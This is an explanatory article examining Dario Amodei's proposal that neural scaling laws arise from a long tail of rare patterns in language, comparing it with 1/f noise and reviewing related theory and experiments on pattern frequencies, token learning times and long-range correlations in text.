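# Long-tailed patterns in data and the 1/f noise analogy as an explanation of neural scaling laws

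## What Amodei proposed and what it is meant to explain

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's prediction error falls as researchers enlarge the network and train it on more data. The error follows a smooth curve that researchers can often extrapolate. For language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, the curve is close to a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. These laws have guided much of the progress in large-scale machine learning, but researchers still do not agree on why they hold.

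Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist and biophysicist and now runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an explanation for neural scaling laws. He suggests that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of increasingly rare and subtle ones, and that a larger model captures more of the tail. In 2024 he compared that tail to 1/f noise, a type of fluctuation common in nature whose power at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f.

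### Loss and scaling laws

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the actual next token was assigned probability p, the penalty is −ln p, measured in units called nats. The penalty is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 4.6 nats for a probability of one in a hundred. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average penalty over a large body of text, and lower is better.

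*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the measurements that made scaling laws famous. Amodei, then at OpenAI, is one of its ten authors, and the paper credits him with guidance throughout the project. The team trained models on web pages, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with about 1.4 tokens to a word. A model that gave every token in that vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

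With enough data, the loss L of a model with N parameters followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The published constants give a loss of about 3.37 nats for a model with 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million, and 2.38 for one billion. Loss followed a similar power law in dataset size, with an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network had little effect. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

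The formula cannot hold for ever, because it sends the loss towards zero and text is partly unpredictable. No model can know which of several reasonable words an author will pick. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out themselves, and later work usually gives the unpredictable part its own term:

L = E + A / N^a

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The term A/N^a is the excess loss, and a is the model-size exponent. A further term, B/D^b, accounts for limited data, where D is the number of training tokens and b is the data exponent. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists two published fits of this form, with model-size exponents of about 0.34 and 0.35. At these values, a tenfold increase in N cuts the excess loss by just over half. These exponents are much larger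 than 0.076 mainly because they describe only the loss above E.

Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, which was the 2020 team's very rough guess for their data. A model with an excess loss of 1 nat would then have a total loss of 2.7. Models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger would have total losses of about 2.15, 1.90 and 1.79. Each tenfold increase in size removes the same share of the excess loss, so the excess plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, while the total flattens out towards 1.7.

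It is easy to see why a bigger model should do better, but harder to explain why one exponent fits models whose sizes differ a millionfold. The law is still only a fit over a finite range, and its exponent changes with the experimental setting, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The 2020 paper offered no solid theory of its laws and called the ones for model size and compute "especially mysterious". It also left open which of its results depended on the structure of language and which would hold for any data. Amodei proposes that the regularity comes from the structure of the data.

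### The answer of August 2023

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* by asking why scaling works. Amodei replied that nobody knows, and that it is "almost entirely an empirical fact". He then offered an explanation but warned that it was hand-waving.

Amodei said that physics has ideas about a long tail, or power law, of correlations or effects. When data have many features, much of what there is to learn is in the fat early part of the distribution. For language, that part includes the existence of parts of speech and the order of nouns and verbs. Increasingly subtle correlations come after it. So it made sense to him that each added order of magnitude captures more of the distribution.

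Amodei did not think this settled the matter. He was still unsure why the loss falls so smoothly with parameters and with data. He could see why the two should grow together, comparing parameters to a bucket and data to water, since a bigger bucket holds proportionally more. But this comparison doesn't explain the shape of the loss curve. He mentioned another possible explanation from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was by then a colleague at Anthropic. Kaplan's work ties scaling to the dimension of the geometric surface (the manifold) on which the data lie. Amodei ended by repeating that nobody really knows the explanation.

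Later in the same conversation, Amodei said that an older type of network, which cannot look far back in a text, would scale with a different slope. If so, the exponent depends on the architecture as well as the data. He also said that if scaling ever stopped working, he would blame the loss, which counts every token equally and so is dominated by whatever accounts for most of the unpredictability in ordinary text. The tokens that matter for, say, very good programming may be so rare that their signal is lost. He did not expect this to happen. But the long-tail picture does imply that a rare pattern can matter a great deal to a user while barely affecting the average loss.

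### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Patel also asked whether one could predict the loss at which a given ability would appear. Amodei answered that this is much harder than predicting the loss itself, a statistical average that researchers can sometimes predict to several significant figures. Abilities such as arithmetic or writing code may appear abruptly. He compared this to being able to predict average weather but not the weather on a particular day.

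He also said that the abruptness can be partly an illusion. When a model learns to add, its rate of correct answers rises suddenly, but the probability it gives to the correct answer may have been climbing for a long time, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Each tenfold rise in that probability lowers the loss on the answer by 2.3 nats, so the loss falls steadily, while a test that marks answers right or wrong would keep showing a score of about zero.

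Later research has largely confirmed the distinction. In 2022, Wei and colleagues named the abilities that appear suddenly "emergent abilities". According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), later work found that most of the jumps vanish under continuous measures, such as the probability of the right answer, and that abilities track the loss more closely than they track parameter count. Some irregularity remains even with better measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. The paper also reports that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they share the same training data, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities.

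Amodei's explanation is therefore about the average loss. A model could learn each pattern suddenly and the average would still fall smoothly, provided there were enough patterns, learned at enough different points. The explanation does not predict when a model will learn a particular skill, such as addition.

### The comparison with 1/f noise

1/f noise does not come up in the 2023 conversation. Amodei names it in a November 2024 interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), when the podcaster Lex Fridman asks for his intuition about why bigger networks trained on more data are more intelligent.

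This time Amodei began with the physics. Add up many independent natural processes and the result tends towards a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, which is narrow. He then brought in "one over F noise and one over X distributions", which he described as another shape that nature converges on, this one produced by processes with many different scales. His example was the electrical noise in a resistor. (He called it thermal noise, which is in fact flat across frequencies; the 1/f part of a resistor's noise is a separate effect.)

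He then listed the patterns in language from simple to complex. Some words, like "the", are far more common than others. Sentences have a basic structure of nouns and verbs, which have to agree. Next come the higher-level structure of the sentence and then the themes of paragraphs. A growing network would capture the simple patterns first, then those further along the tail. If the tail is as smooth as 1/f noise, the improvement will be smooth too.

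Amodei illustrated the order of learning with networks of different sizes. He said a tiny network produces sentences with a verb, an adjective and a noun, but chooses the words so badly that the sentences make no sense. A slightly larger one produces good sentences but poor paragraphs. To explain the long tail, he pointed to the history of language, which has evolved along with people and has common and rare words, clichés and novel ideas. He guessed that ideas also follow a long-tailed distribution, and called this "pure speculation".

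In 2024 Amodei attributed the smoothness of scaling, which he had left unexplained in 2023, to the smoothness of the long tail. He used the comparison with physics to make a smooth tail believable. He has not presented this as a settled view. When Patel recalled the old question in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei listed the ingredients that scaling needs, such as compute and broad data, and said that the laws for training on text were still holding, but he did not return to the long tail.

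### The argument as premises

Put in order, the two interviews yield this argument:

1. Language contains patterns of widely varying frequency.
2. The tail of rare patterns is smooth, without gaps or sudden drops.
3. Networks learn common patterns before rare ones, and larger networks get further down the tail.
4. So the loss falls smoothly as networks grow.
5. Smooth tails of this kind arise naturally in processes with many scales, as in 1/f noise, so it is no surprise to find one in language.

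The comparison with 1/f noise enters only at premise 5, and only to make premise 2 plausible. Someone could establish the smooth tail directly by counting patterns in text, so premises 1 to 3 would still support the conclusion even if the analogy failed. If the analogy held, it would make the explanation general. Amodei told Fridman that the same scaling pattern had turned up in images, video and mathematics, and an explanation based on a peculiarity of human language could not cover those.

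Premise 5 is also the weakest as it stands. The Gaussian is common because of the central limit theorem, which gives conditions under which sums of independent quantities converge to it. Amodei speaks of 1/f noise as if something similar were at work, but he names no mechanism. Power laws that look alike on a graph can have unrelated causes. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), an essay on power laws in nature, notes that researchers have proposed separate generating processes for 1/f noise and for Zipf's law, the finding that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. The essay treats the question of why data have such structure as unanswered.

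Premise 1 is also ambiguous, because Amodei's phrase "rarer and more complex patterns" combines two ways in which the patterns he lists differ. A novel idea is rare, in that few texts contain it. The theme of a paragraph is not rare, since nearly every paragraph has one, but it is hard to learn because it appears only faintly, in dependencies between words that may be a hundred tokens apart. Zipf's law describes rarity, while 1/f noise describes fluctuations on different time scales, which is closer to the case of the paragraph. A tail of rare items and a tail of long-range dependencies are different properties of a text, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

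The largest gap in Amodei's argument is the step to its conclusion, because a smooth tail need not produce the power law that the measurements show. If each pattern were half as common as the one before it, the tail would be smooth, but the first twenty patterns would cover all but about a millionth of the total. The excess loss of a network that learned patterns in proportion to its size would then fall exponentially, not as a power law. Explaining the observed curve requires a tail that is heavy in a particular way and a rule for how many patterns a network of a given size can hold. Amodei supplied neither, so his argument predicts no exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formula for the data exponent. It said that no earlier theory could predict such exponents for a modern language model trained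 on real text.

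## How a long tail of rare patterns can produce a power-law loss

Before Amodei gave his explanation to Patel, researchers had already proposed both missing pieces: a suitably heavy tail and a rule for how many patterns a network can learn. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derived a power law for growing amounts of data, and *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to growing networks.

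### From the frequency of patterns to the loss

Suppose that predicting each token depends on exactly one pattern from an endless list, ranked from the commonest to the rarest. The pattern of rank k comes up with a probability proportional to k^-(1+a), where a is a positive number. A network pays a fixed extra penalty whenever a pattern it has not learned comes up, and none for a pattern it has learned. If it has learned the n commonest patterns, its excess loss is proportional to the total probability of all the rest:

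excess loss ∝ Σ (k > n) k^-(1+a) ≈ ∫ (n to ∞) k^-(1+a) dk = n^-a / a

So the excess loss is a power law in n, the number of patterns learned. To relate n to the parameter count N, Michaud and colleagues assume that every pattern takes up the same amount of a network's capacity. Then n is proportional to N and the excess loss falls as N^-a, so the model-size exponent is a.

For data, they assume that a network learns a pattern once it has appeared some fixed number of times in training. In D tokens of text, the pattern of rank k appears roughly in proportion to D × k^-(1+a), so the rarest pattern to reach the threshold has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). Substituting that rank for n in n^-a gives an excess loss that falls as D^(-a/(1+a)), so the data exponent is a/(1+a).

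With a = 0.5, the most common pattern accounts for 38 percent of all cases, and a network that has learned 100 patterns has 7.6 percent of cases left to learn. A network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many patterns, which cuts the excess loss to 32 percent of its former value. Ten times the data lets a network learn only 4.6 times as many patterns, because most of the additional text repeats patterns it has already learned. This cuts the excess loss to 46 percent.

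Hutter, at DeepMind, reached the same data exponent with an even simpler learner, which memorises labelled items and makes mistakes only on items it has never seen. He called this learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but believed it captured a true reason for the scaling with data.

The penalties for unlearned patterns need not all be equal. When Michaud and colleagues made the penalty larger for rarer patterns, the result changed only by a logarithmic factor. The prediction that the exponent for data is always smaller than the one for model size is more vulnerable, because Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite. Their result does not support the theory, but it is a poor test, because their exponents describe the total loss and the theory is about the excess loss.

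### Tails that give other curves

The tail that Amodei named in 2024, 1/x, is the case a = 0, and it does not give a power law. The sum of 1/k over an endless list is infinite, so the list has to stop at some number of patterns K. After n patterns, the share still to be learned is roughly

1 − (ln n / ln K)

which falls in a straight line against the logarithm of n and reaches zero when n = K. The table compares this with the tail for a = 0.5.

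| Patterns learned | Still to learn, a = 0.5 | Still to learn, exact 1/x tail with a million patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 80% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0% |

Each tenfold increase captures another 16 percent of the whole when the tail is 1/x, and about two thirds of what remains when a = 0.5. Amodei's 2023 remark that "every log or order of magnitude that you add" captures more of the distribution is true of both columns. But the loss is not a power law if each order of magnitude captures an equal amount, as the remark might suggest. The tail must be somewhat steeper than 1/x to produce the power law that researchers measure.

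The two curves are hard to tell apart over a short range, particularly when a is small. Over a long range, the excess loss from a 1/x tail bends downwards on logarithmic axes, because each equal drop is a larger fraction of the excess loss that remains.

A tail with gaps would give a visibly uneven curve. Suppose 100 common patterns share half the total probability and a million rare ones share the other half, with nothing in between. By Hutter's formula, his memorising learner would have an error of about 50 percent after 1,000 examples, 48 percent after 100,000, and 0.3 percent after 10 million. Plotted against the number of patterns learned, the error would show a sharp bend instead of this early plateau, because each pattern after the hundredth would reduce it 10,000 times less than each earlier one. The measured curves show nothing like this, so if the theory is right, the tail of language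 has no large gaps.

If K patterns are instead all equally common, the error of Hutter's learner falls exponentially with data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes the same contrast, in which a single learner produces an exponential curve on uniform data and a power law on Zipf-distributed data. Hutter also tried patterns whose frequency falls exponentially with rank. The error then followed a power law in data, but with an exponent of 1, far steeper than most experiments find. A power law in data is therefore weak evidence for a heavy tail, and the small exponents found in most experiments are better evidence.

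### Single words as the patterns

The best-known long tail in language is Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency falls with its rank k as about k^-1. Researchers noticed it more than a century ago and have since examined it in a hundred languages. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) calls it a stylised fact, meaning that no simple formula fits it exactly. An exponent of 1 corresponds to a = 0, so if single words were the patterns that matter, the excess loss should fall linearly with the logarithm of size rather than as a power law.

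Two studies of the bigram model, a very simple language model that predicts each token only from the one before it, support this. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) show that with a vocabulary of d tokens whose frequencies follow 1/k, basic gradient descent needs roughly d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its starting value. After t steps, the remaining fraction is therefore about 1 − (ln t / ln d), the same straight line as before. When the frequencies fall more steeply than 1/k, the error follows a power law in steps with exponent a/(1+a). For Zipf-distributed tokens, sign descent, a stand-in for the Adam method that trains most language models, needs a number of steps that grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size.

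Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, varied the size of the model instead. They gave each token a fixed random code of N numbers, with N smaller than the vocabulary size d, and optimized the rest of the model under that constraint. Nothing in this set-up makes the model learn patterns one at a time or in any particular order. But the best fit reproduces the predictions for common tokens almost fully and those for rare tokens hardly at all, which is premise 3 of Amodei's argument in a graded form. If token frequencies fall as k^-(1+a), the error falls as N^-a, in agreement with the tail sum. If they fall as exactly 1/k, the error is proportional to log(d/N) / log d, which is again a straight line against log N. With a flatter distribution, the error barely falls until N is comparable to d.

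Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 in two text collections, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, and their formulas matched the errors of models trained on samples of both. Both exponents are slightly below 1, but a power-law loss requires an exponent above 1.

A single exponent also oversimplifies word frequencies. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites a finding that, in many languages, the frequency distribution changes at about one occurrence in 10,000 words. Converted into ranks, the figures imply frequencies of roughly 1/k for common words and roughly k^-1.4 for rarer ones. That would put a near 0.4 for the rare words, which is enough for a power law. But a large language model's loss depends on much more than the frequencies of single words. If the long-tail explanation is correct, the relevant patterns are probably larger than words, and their frequencies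 are much harder to count.

### Skills as the patterns

Michaud and colleagues proposed that the patterns are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns quanta in order of how useful they are for prediction.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses a toy task to show that the mechanism can work. The task has 500 subtasks, and each is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with a = 0.4. On each subtask, a small network's loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped quickly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

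Even here, the exponents did not quite match the theory. The number of training steps needed for a subtask should have been inversely proportional to its frequency, but it grew more slowly as frequency fell. As a result, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 in training steps, instead of the predicted 0.29. When the team varied a, the model-size exponent was lower than predicted for small values of a and higher for large ones. They suspected that larger networks learn more easily, in addition to holding more skills.

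Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They used the Pythia models, a public family ranging here from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. After leaving out the largest model, which did not fit the curve, they found a model-size exponent of 0.083. By their theory, the frequencies of the quanta should then fall with rank k as k^-1.083. To find the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which training would move the model's parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with rank as about k^-1.24.

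Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, and a check on the toy task gave 1.1 where the true value was 1.4. The predicted exponent is also uncertain, because the published fits to the excess loss, with exponents near 0.34, would imply k^-1.34 instead. The measured value lies between the two predictions and can't be used to choose between them. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how factual recall improves with model size and topic frequency, reached a similar exponent from counts of scholarly concepts and calls the agreement striking, but with an error of 0.2 in one of the two exponents, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

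The Pythia results also raised a problem for the idea of discrete skills. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that predicting most tokens relies on several quanta, but granted that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also noted that skills may depend on one another. If a common skill depends on a rare one, frequency alone cannot determine the order in which a network learns them. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a more general version of the theory, still treats the patterns as independent.

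### Following single tokens through training

The largest test so far tracks individual tokens instead of trying to identify skills. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, analysed more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They wanted to know whether the loss on each token falls as a power law or drops suddenly, at a time that varies from token to token.

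They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to it:

loss at t ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the sigmoid function, λ sets how sharp the drop is, and τ is the learning time, the value of t at the middle of the drop. Depending on the experiment, t is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The results for steps come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. For data, the team trained a smaller model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, and for model size, they trained 60 models on 10 billion tokens each.

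The loss on most tokens stayed on a plateau, dropped within a limited interval and levelled off again. Each token's loss dropped at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. The learning times had a heavy tail that was close to a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. When aligned by learning time, the drops had nearly identical average shapes.

Wang and colleagues then replaced each token's drop with this average shape, placed at that token's learning time, and added the shapes together. The sum closely matched the slope of the real loss curve for steps, data and model size. In a further check on models with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the slope, across several mixtures of text and two ways of dividing it into tokens.

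Much of this agreement follows from the loss being the average of the token losses. Its slope is the average of their slopes, and curves that fit the individual tokens must average to roughly the right loss. If the drops are also short and similar in size, the slope at any moment is roughly proportional to the number of tokens dropping at that moment. When the excess loss falls as t^-b, its slope falls as t^-(1+b), so the density of learning times must fall at the same rate. The power law in the learning times is then the same fact as the power law in the loss, so it does not explain it.

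The similarity of the drops is a real finding, however, because late tokens could have had larger or slower drops than early ones, and timing alone would then not have been enough to recover the curve. Across seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, the median drop size stayed within 5 percent of the overall median. Describing each token by a single drop is still in some tension with the Pythia results, where most tokens improved at several model sizes. A sigmoid picks out one main drop even if the real curve has several, and Wang and colleagues present it as a way to find the dominant event rather than as an exact description.

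Explaining the learning times requires a cause that can be measured separately from the loss, and Wang and colleagues found two candidates. On average, models learned tokens later if they were rarer or needed more context. The team measured the context a token needed as the shortest stretch of preceding text that recovered 90 percent of the model's full performance. The trend with context continued beyond 256 tokens. Models therefore seem to learn late both what is rare and what depends on distant text, the two properties that premise 1 combines. The team did not calculate how much of the tail each property accounts for.

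They also sketched why the frequencies of the patterns themselves might follow a power law. Complex patterns combine simpler ones, so each level of complexity has more patterns than the one below, but each pattern is rarer. If each level has ten times as many patterns and each is 20 times rarer, frequency falls with rank k as about k^-1.3. If each is only ten times rarer, every level has the same total frequency and the result is the 1/x tail. This would make a smooth, heavy tail unsurprising, but the growth rates are assumptions that nobody has measured in text.

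### Changing the data

Experiments that alter the training data can show more than a reconstruction can. Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with one to ten operations, which let them choose how common each level of difficulty was. When all ten levels were equally common, the model learned them in order from easy to hard, but the total loss fell in a nearly straight line, with no clear power law. The distribution of difficulty evidently affects the shape of the loss curve.

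The other half of the test is less conclusive. The team repeated the experiment with the frequency of each level proportional to the inverse square of its length. The model again learned the easy problems first, and the team could again reconstruct the slope of the loss from the learning times. But the paper does not report that the loss became a power law, which the long-tail explanation requires, and ten levels may be too few to produce one.

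On real text, the team used learning times to choose which samples to train a model on next. They ranked samples by how many of their tokens a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then trained from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples and fewer of the low-ranking ones. The validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture. A second method, which adjusted the mixture throughout training, settled at a speed-up of about 1.12 times.

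The gains were much larger on the arithmetic problems, where the team could control everything. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture to problems the model was about to learn made it reach a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times sooner. More of the individual drops in loss happened early, but they did not get bigger. Models also learned the levels in largely the same order when the mixture changed, with a correlation of 0.87 between the order for a model trained on equally common levels and the order for one trained on the skewed version.

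These interventions show that learning times provide usable information about the data, which simply relabelling the loss curve would not. But they do not show that the frequencies of patterns in language set the exponent. To test that, researchers would have to make the tail of real text steeper or flatter by a known amount and check that the exponent changed according to the formulas a and a/(1+a). Michaud and colleagues have varied the tail this way only in their toy task, where the loss remained a power law but its exponents differed from the predicted values.

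## 1/f noise and correlations that fade slowly with distance

Premise 5 of Amodei's argument is that processes with many scales naturally produce smooth long tails, and 1/f noise is his example. The premise depends on how 1/f noise arises and whether language resembles it.

### Noise in a resistor

Any fluctuating signal, such as the voltage across a resistor, is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Its power spectrum shows how much of the variation falls in each narrow band of frequencies. White noise has a flat spectrum, with equal power in bands of equal width, so the range from 10 to 100 hertz holds ten times as much power as the range from 1 to 10 hertz. In 1/f noise, slower fluctuations are stronger, and the two ranges hold equal power.

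The thermal noise that Amodei mentioned to Fridman comes from the random motion of electrons, and its spectrum is flat at all ordinary frequencies. John Johnson measured it and Harry Nyquist explained it in 1928. A resistor also produces 1/f noise, mainly when a current flows through it, because its resistance drifts slightly and the current turns the drift into a changing voltage. According to a textbook chapter, *1/f Noise and Random Telegraph Signals*, practically all electronic devices have 1/f noise in addition to thermal noise, and its physical mechanism is still not completely clear.

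Resistors do show 1/f noise, so the example is still valid despite the error. But the noise that physicists can derive from general principles has a flat spectrum, which is a difficulty for the premise that nature converges on 1/f noise.

### Spectra, sizes and correlations

Amodei mentioned 1/f noise and 1/x distributions together, but a 1/f spectrum concerns the order of events in time, while a 1/x distribution concerns how often each size occurs, regardless of order. A third property, correlation decay, is how fast the dependence between two points weakens as the distance between them grows. Correlation decay and the spectrum can each be calculated from the other, but neither determines the distribution of sizes. In *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the link between power-law correlations and power-law sizes "tenuous, at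 best" and says that physicists tend to conflate the two.

Shuffling the words of a book removes the correlations between them and flattens the spectrum, but every word keeps its frequency, so Zipf's law still holds. Conversely, adding up simple Gaussian processes can produce 1/f noise whose values follow a bell curve. Amodei's contrast between the narrow Gaussian and 1/f noise therefore compares a distribution of values with a spectrum, and one signal can have both.

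Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld devised a famous sandpile model in 1987 to explain 1/f noise. But *1/x power-law in a close proximity of the Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld sandpile* (Shapoval, Shapoval and Shnirman, 2021) reports that 34 years of work on the model's successors had failed to produce a 1/x distribution of sizes, and it obtains one by returning to the original model.

### How many processes add up to 1/f

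The standard derivation of 1/f noise does resemble Amodei's picture. It starts from a relaxation process, a fluctuation that dies away over a typical time τ. In a very small transistor, a single defect can capture an electron and release it again, so that the current jumps between two levels. The spectrum of one such process, with ω standing for 2π times the frequency, is

S(ω) ∝ τ / (1 + ω²τ²)

This is flat at low frequencies and falls as 1/ω² at high ones, so a single process does not give 1/f noise. Now add many processes, with relaxation times between τ₁ and τ₂ and a density proportional to 1/τ. There are then as many processes with times between 1 and 10 milliseconds as between 10 and 100. The sum is

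S(ω) ∝ ∫ (τ₁ to τ₂) (1/τ) × τ / (1 + ω²τ²) dτ = [arctan(ωτ₂) − arctan(ωτ₁)] / ω

For frequencies well inside the range, the bracket is close to π/2, so the spectrum is proportional to 1/ω. According to *1/f Noise and Random Telegraph Signals*, the 1/f noise in large transistors is the sum of many such jumps.

The sum is smooth even with few processes. If each tenfold range contains just one relaxation time and all the processes are equally strong, the total stays within 6 percent of an exact 1/f curve. Keshner (1982) likewise put the minimum number of variables at about one per tenfold range of frequency. So Amodei is right that a sum over many scales can easily be smooth, provided no part of the range is empty.

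The slope, however, comes from the assumed spread of relaxation times. If their density is proportional to τ^(α−2) instead of 1/τ, the same calculation gives 1/f^α. In transistors, the 1/τ density has a physical explanation. The time an electron needs to tunnel into a defect grows exponentially with the defect's depth, so defects at evenly spaced depths have relaxation times evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

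The sudden drops in loss on individual tokens add up in much the same way. If the drops are equal in size and the learning times are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, like the relaxation times behind 1/f noise, each tenfold increase in data removes the same amount of loss, which gives the straight line of the 1/x tail. For the excess loss to follow a power law with exponent b, each tenfold range must contain only 10^-b times as much of the total drop as the range before it. The analogy explains why sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve, but it doesn't explain the spread of the steps, which determines the exponent.

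### Does anything converge on 1/f?

Amodei called 1/f "some kind of natural convergent distribution". The closest thing to a theorem behind this concerns products. When many independent random factors multiply, their logarithms add, so by the central limit theorem the logarithm of the product tends towards a bell curve. The product itself then has what statisticians call a log-normal distribution. Montroll and Shlesinger (1982), in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails*, connected such distributions with 1/f noise, because a wide log-normal can pass for 1/x over a long range. On logarithmic axes, the slope of its density is

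slope = −1 − ln(x/m) / σ²

where m is the median and σ is the spread of the logarithm. With 25 factors, each typically varying by a factor of 2.7 either way, σ is 5. The slope then stays between −0.8 and −1.2 over more than four powers of ten. If relaxation times are products of this kind, their sum will look like 1/f noise without anyone having assumed an exact 1/τ spread.

This is the strongest argument for premise 5, since many things plausibly depend on a product of factors, perhaps including how hard a pattern is to learn. But the product of many factors tends toward a log-normal distribution, which resembles 1/x only around its middle. Log-normal learning times would not give a power law in the loss either, because a power law has a constant exponent. If σ were 5 and all drops in loss were equal, the exponent of the excess loss would be 0.16 at the median learning time and 0.31 at 150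 times the median.

Other mechanisms produce other exponents. *A General Mechanical Model for |f|^α Spectral Density Random Noise* (1968) showed that random disturbances, under certain constraints, can generate any power-law spectrum between flat and 1/f². Researchers also use the term "1/f noise" loosely. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, a review, gives 0.5 to 1.5 as the range of exponents they commonly accept. The Gaussian limit, by contrast, has a fixed shape. Shalizi points out that many mechanisms produce power laws, so finding a power law is little evidence for any particular mechanism. A researcher has to look for a further consequence that rival mechanisms do not share, which for language means measuring text.

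### Why correlations in text might follow a power law

Ebeling and Pöschel studied long-range correlations in literary English in 1994. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, cite that study as evidence that the mutual information between two words, or how much knowing one helps predict the other, falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. In 2017 Lin and Tegmark proposed that this happens because language is hierarchical. They proved that a grammar that builds text as a branching tree produces this kind of decay.

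The argument is short. Suppose each symbol in the tree produces two symbols below it, and the words are at the bottom. Each link passes on a fraction q of the correlation, so two words separated by Δ links have a correlation of q^Δ, which is exponential decay. But doubling the distance between two words in the text adds only about two links to the path between them, one up and one down. For words r places apart, Δ is about 2 log₂ r, so

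correlation ≈ q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q)

Since q is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the correlation falls as a power of r. If each link keeps 73 percent of the correlation, it falls as r^-0.9. For weak correlations, mutual information scales as the square of the correlation, so it would fall as r^-1.8.

Physicists often associate power-law correlations with a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. Kühn and Rosenow tested whether a hierarchical language needs similar tuning. They generated sequences of 1,024 symbols from an artificial grammar with a fixed tree structure and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the generator favours likely symbols. The exponent changed gradually with temperature, but the decay stayed close to a power law at every temperature they tried. At high temperatures, however, as few as three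 levels of the tree rose above the sampling noise. A tree of fixed shape is a crude model of language, but it gives Amodei a better reason to expect smoothness than resistor noise does, because language also has a hierarchy, with words inside phrases and phrases inside sentences.

### From rare words to long contexts

A text also becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of it. Hilberg's hypothesis, from around 1990, describes how quickly this happens. The total unpredictability, or entropy, of a stretch of t tokens has a part proportional to t, and Hilberg proposed that the remainder grows as t^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The uncertainty about the next token then falls towards its limit as t^-(1−θ). Hilberg estimated θ at about 0.5 from scant evidence on stretches of up to about 100 symbols. Later estimates, from a compression algorithm run on far larger collections, were about 0.8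 and varied little between languages.

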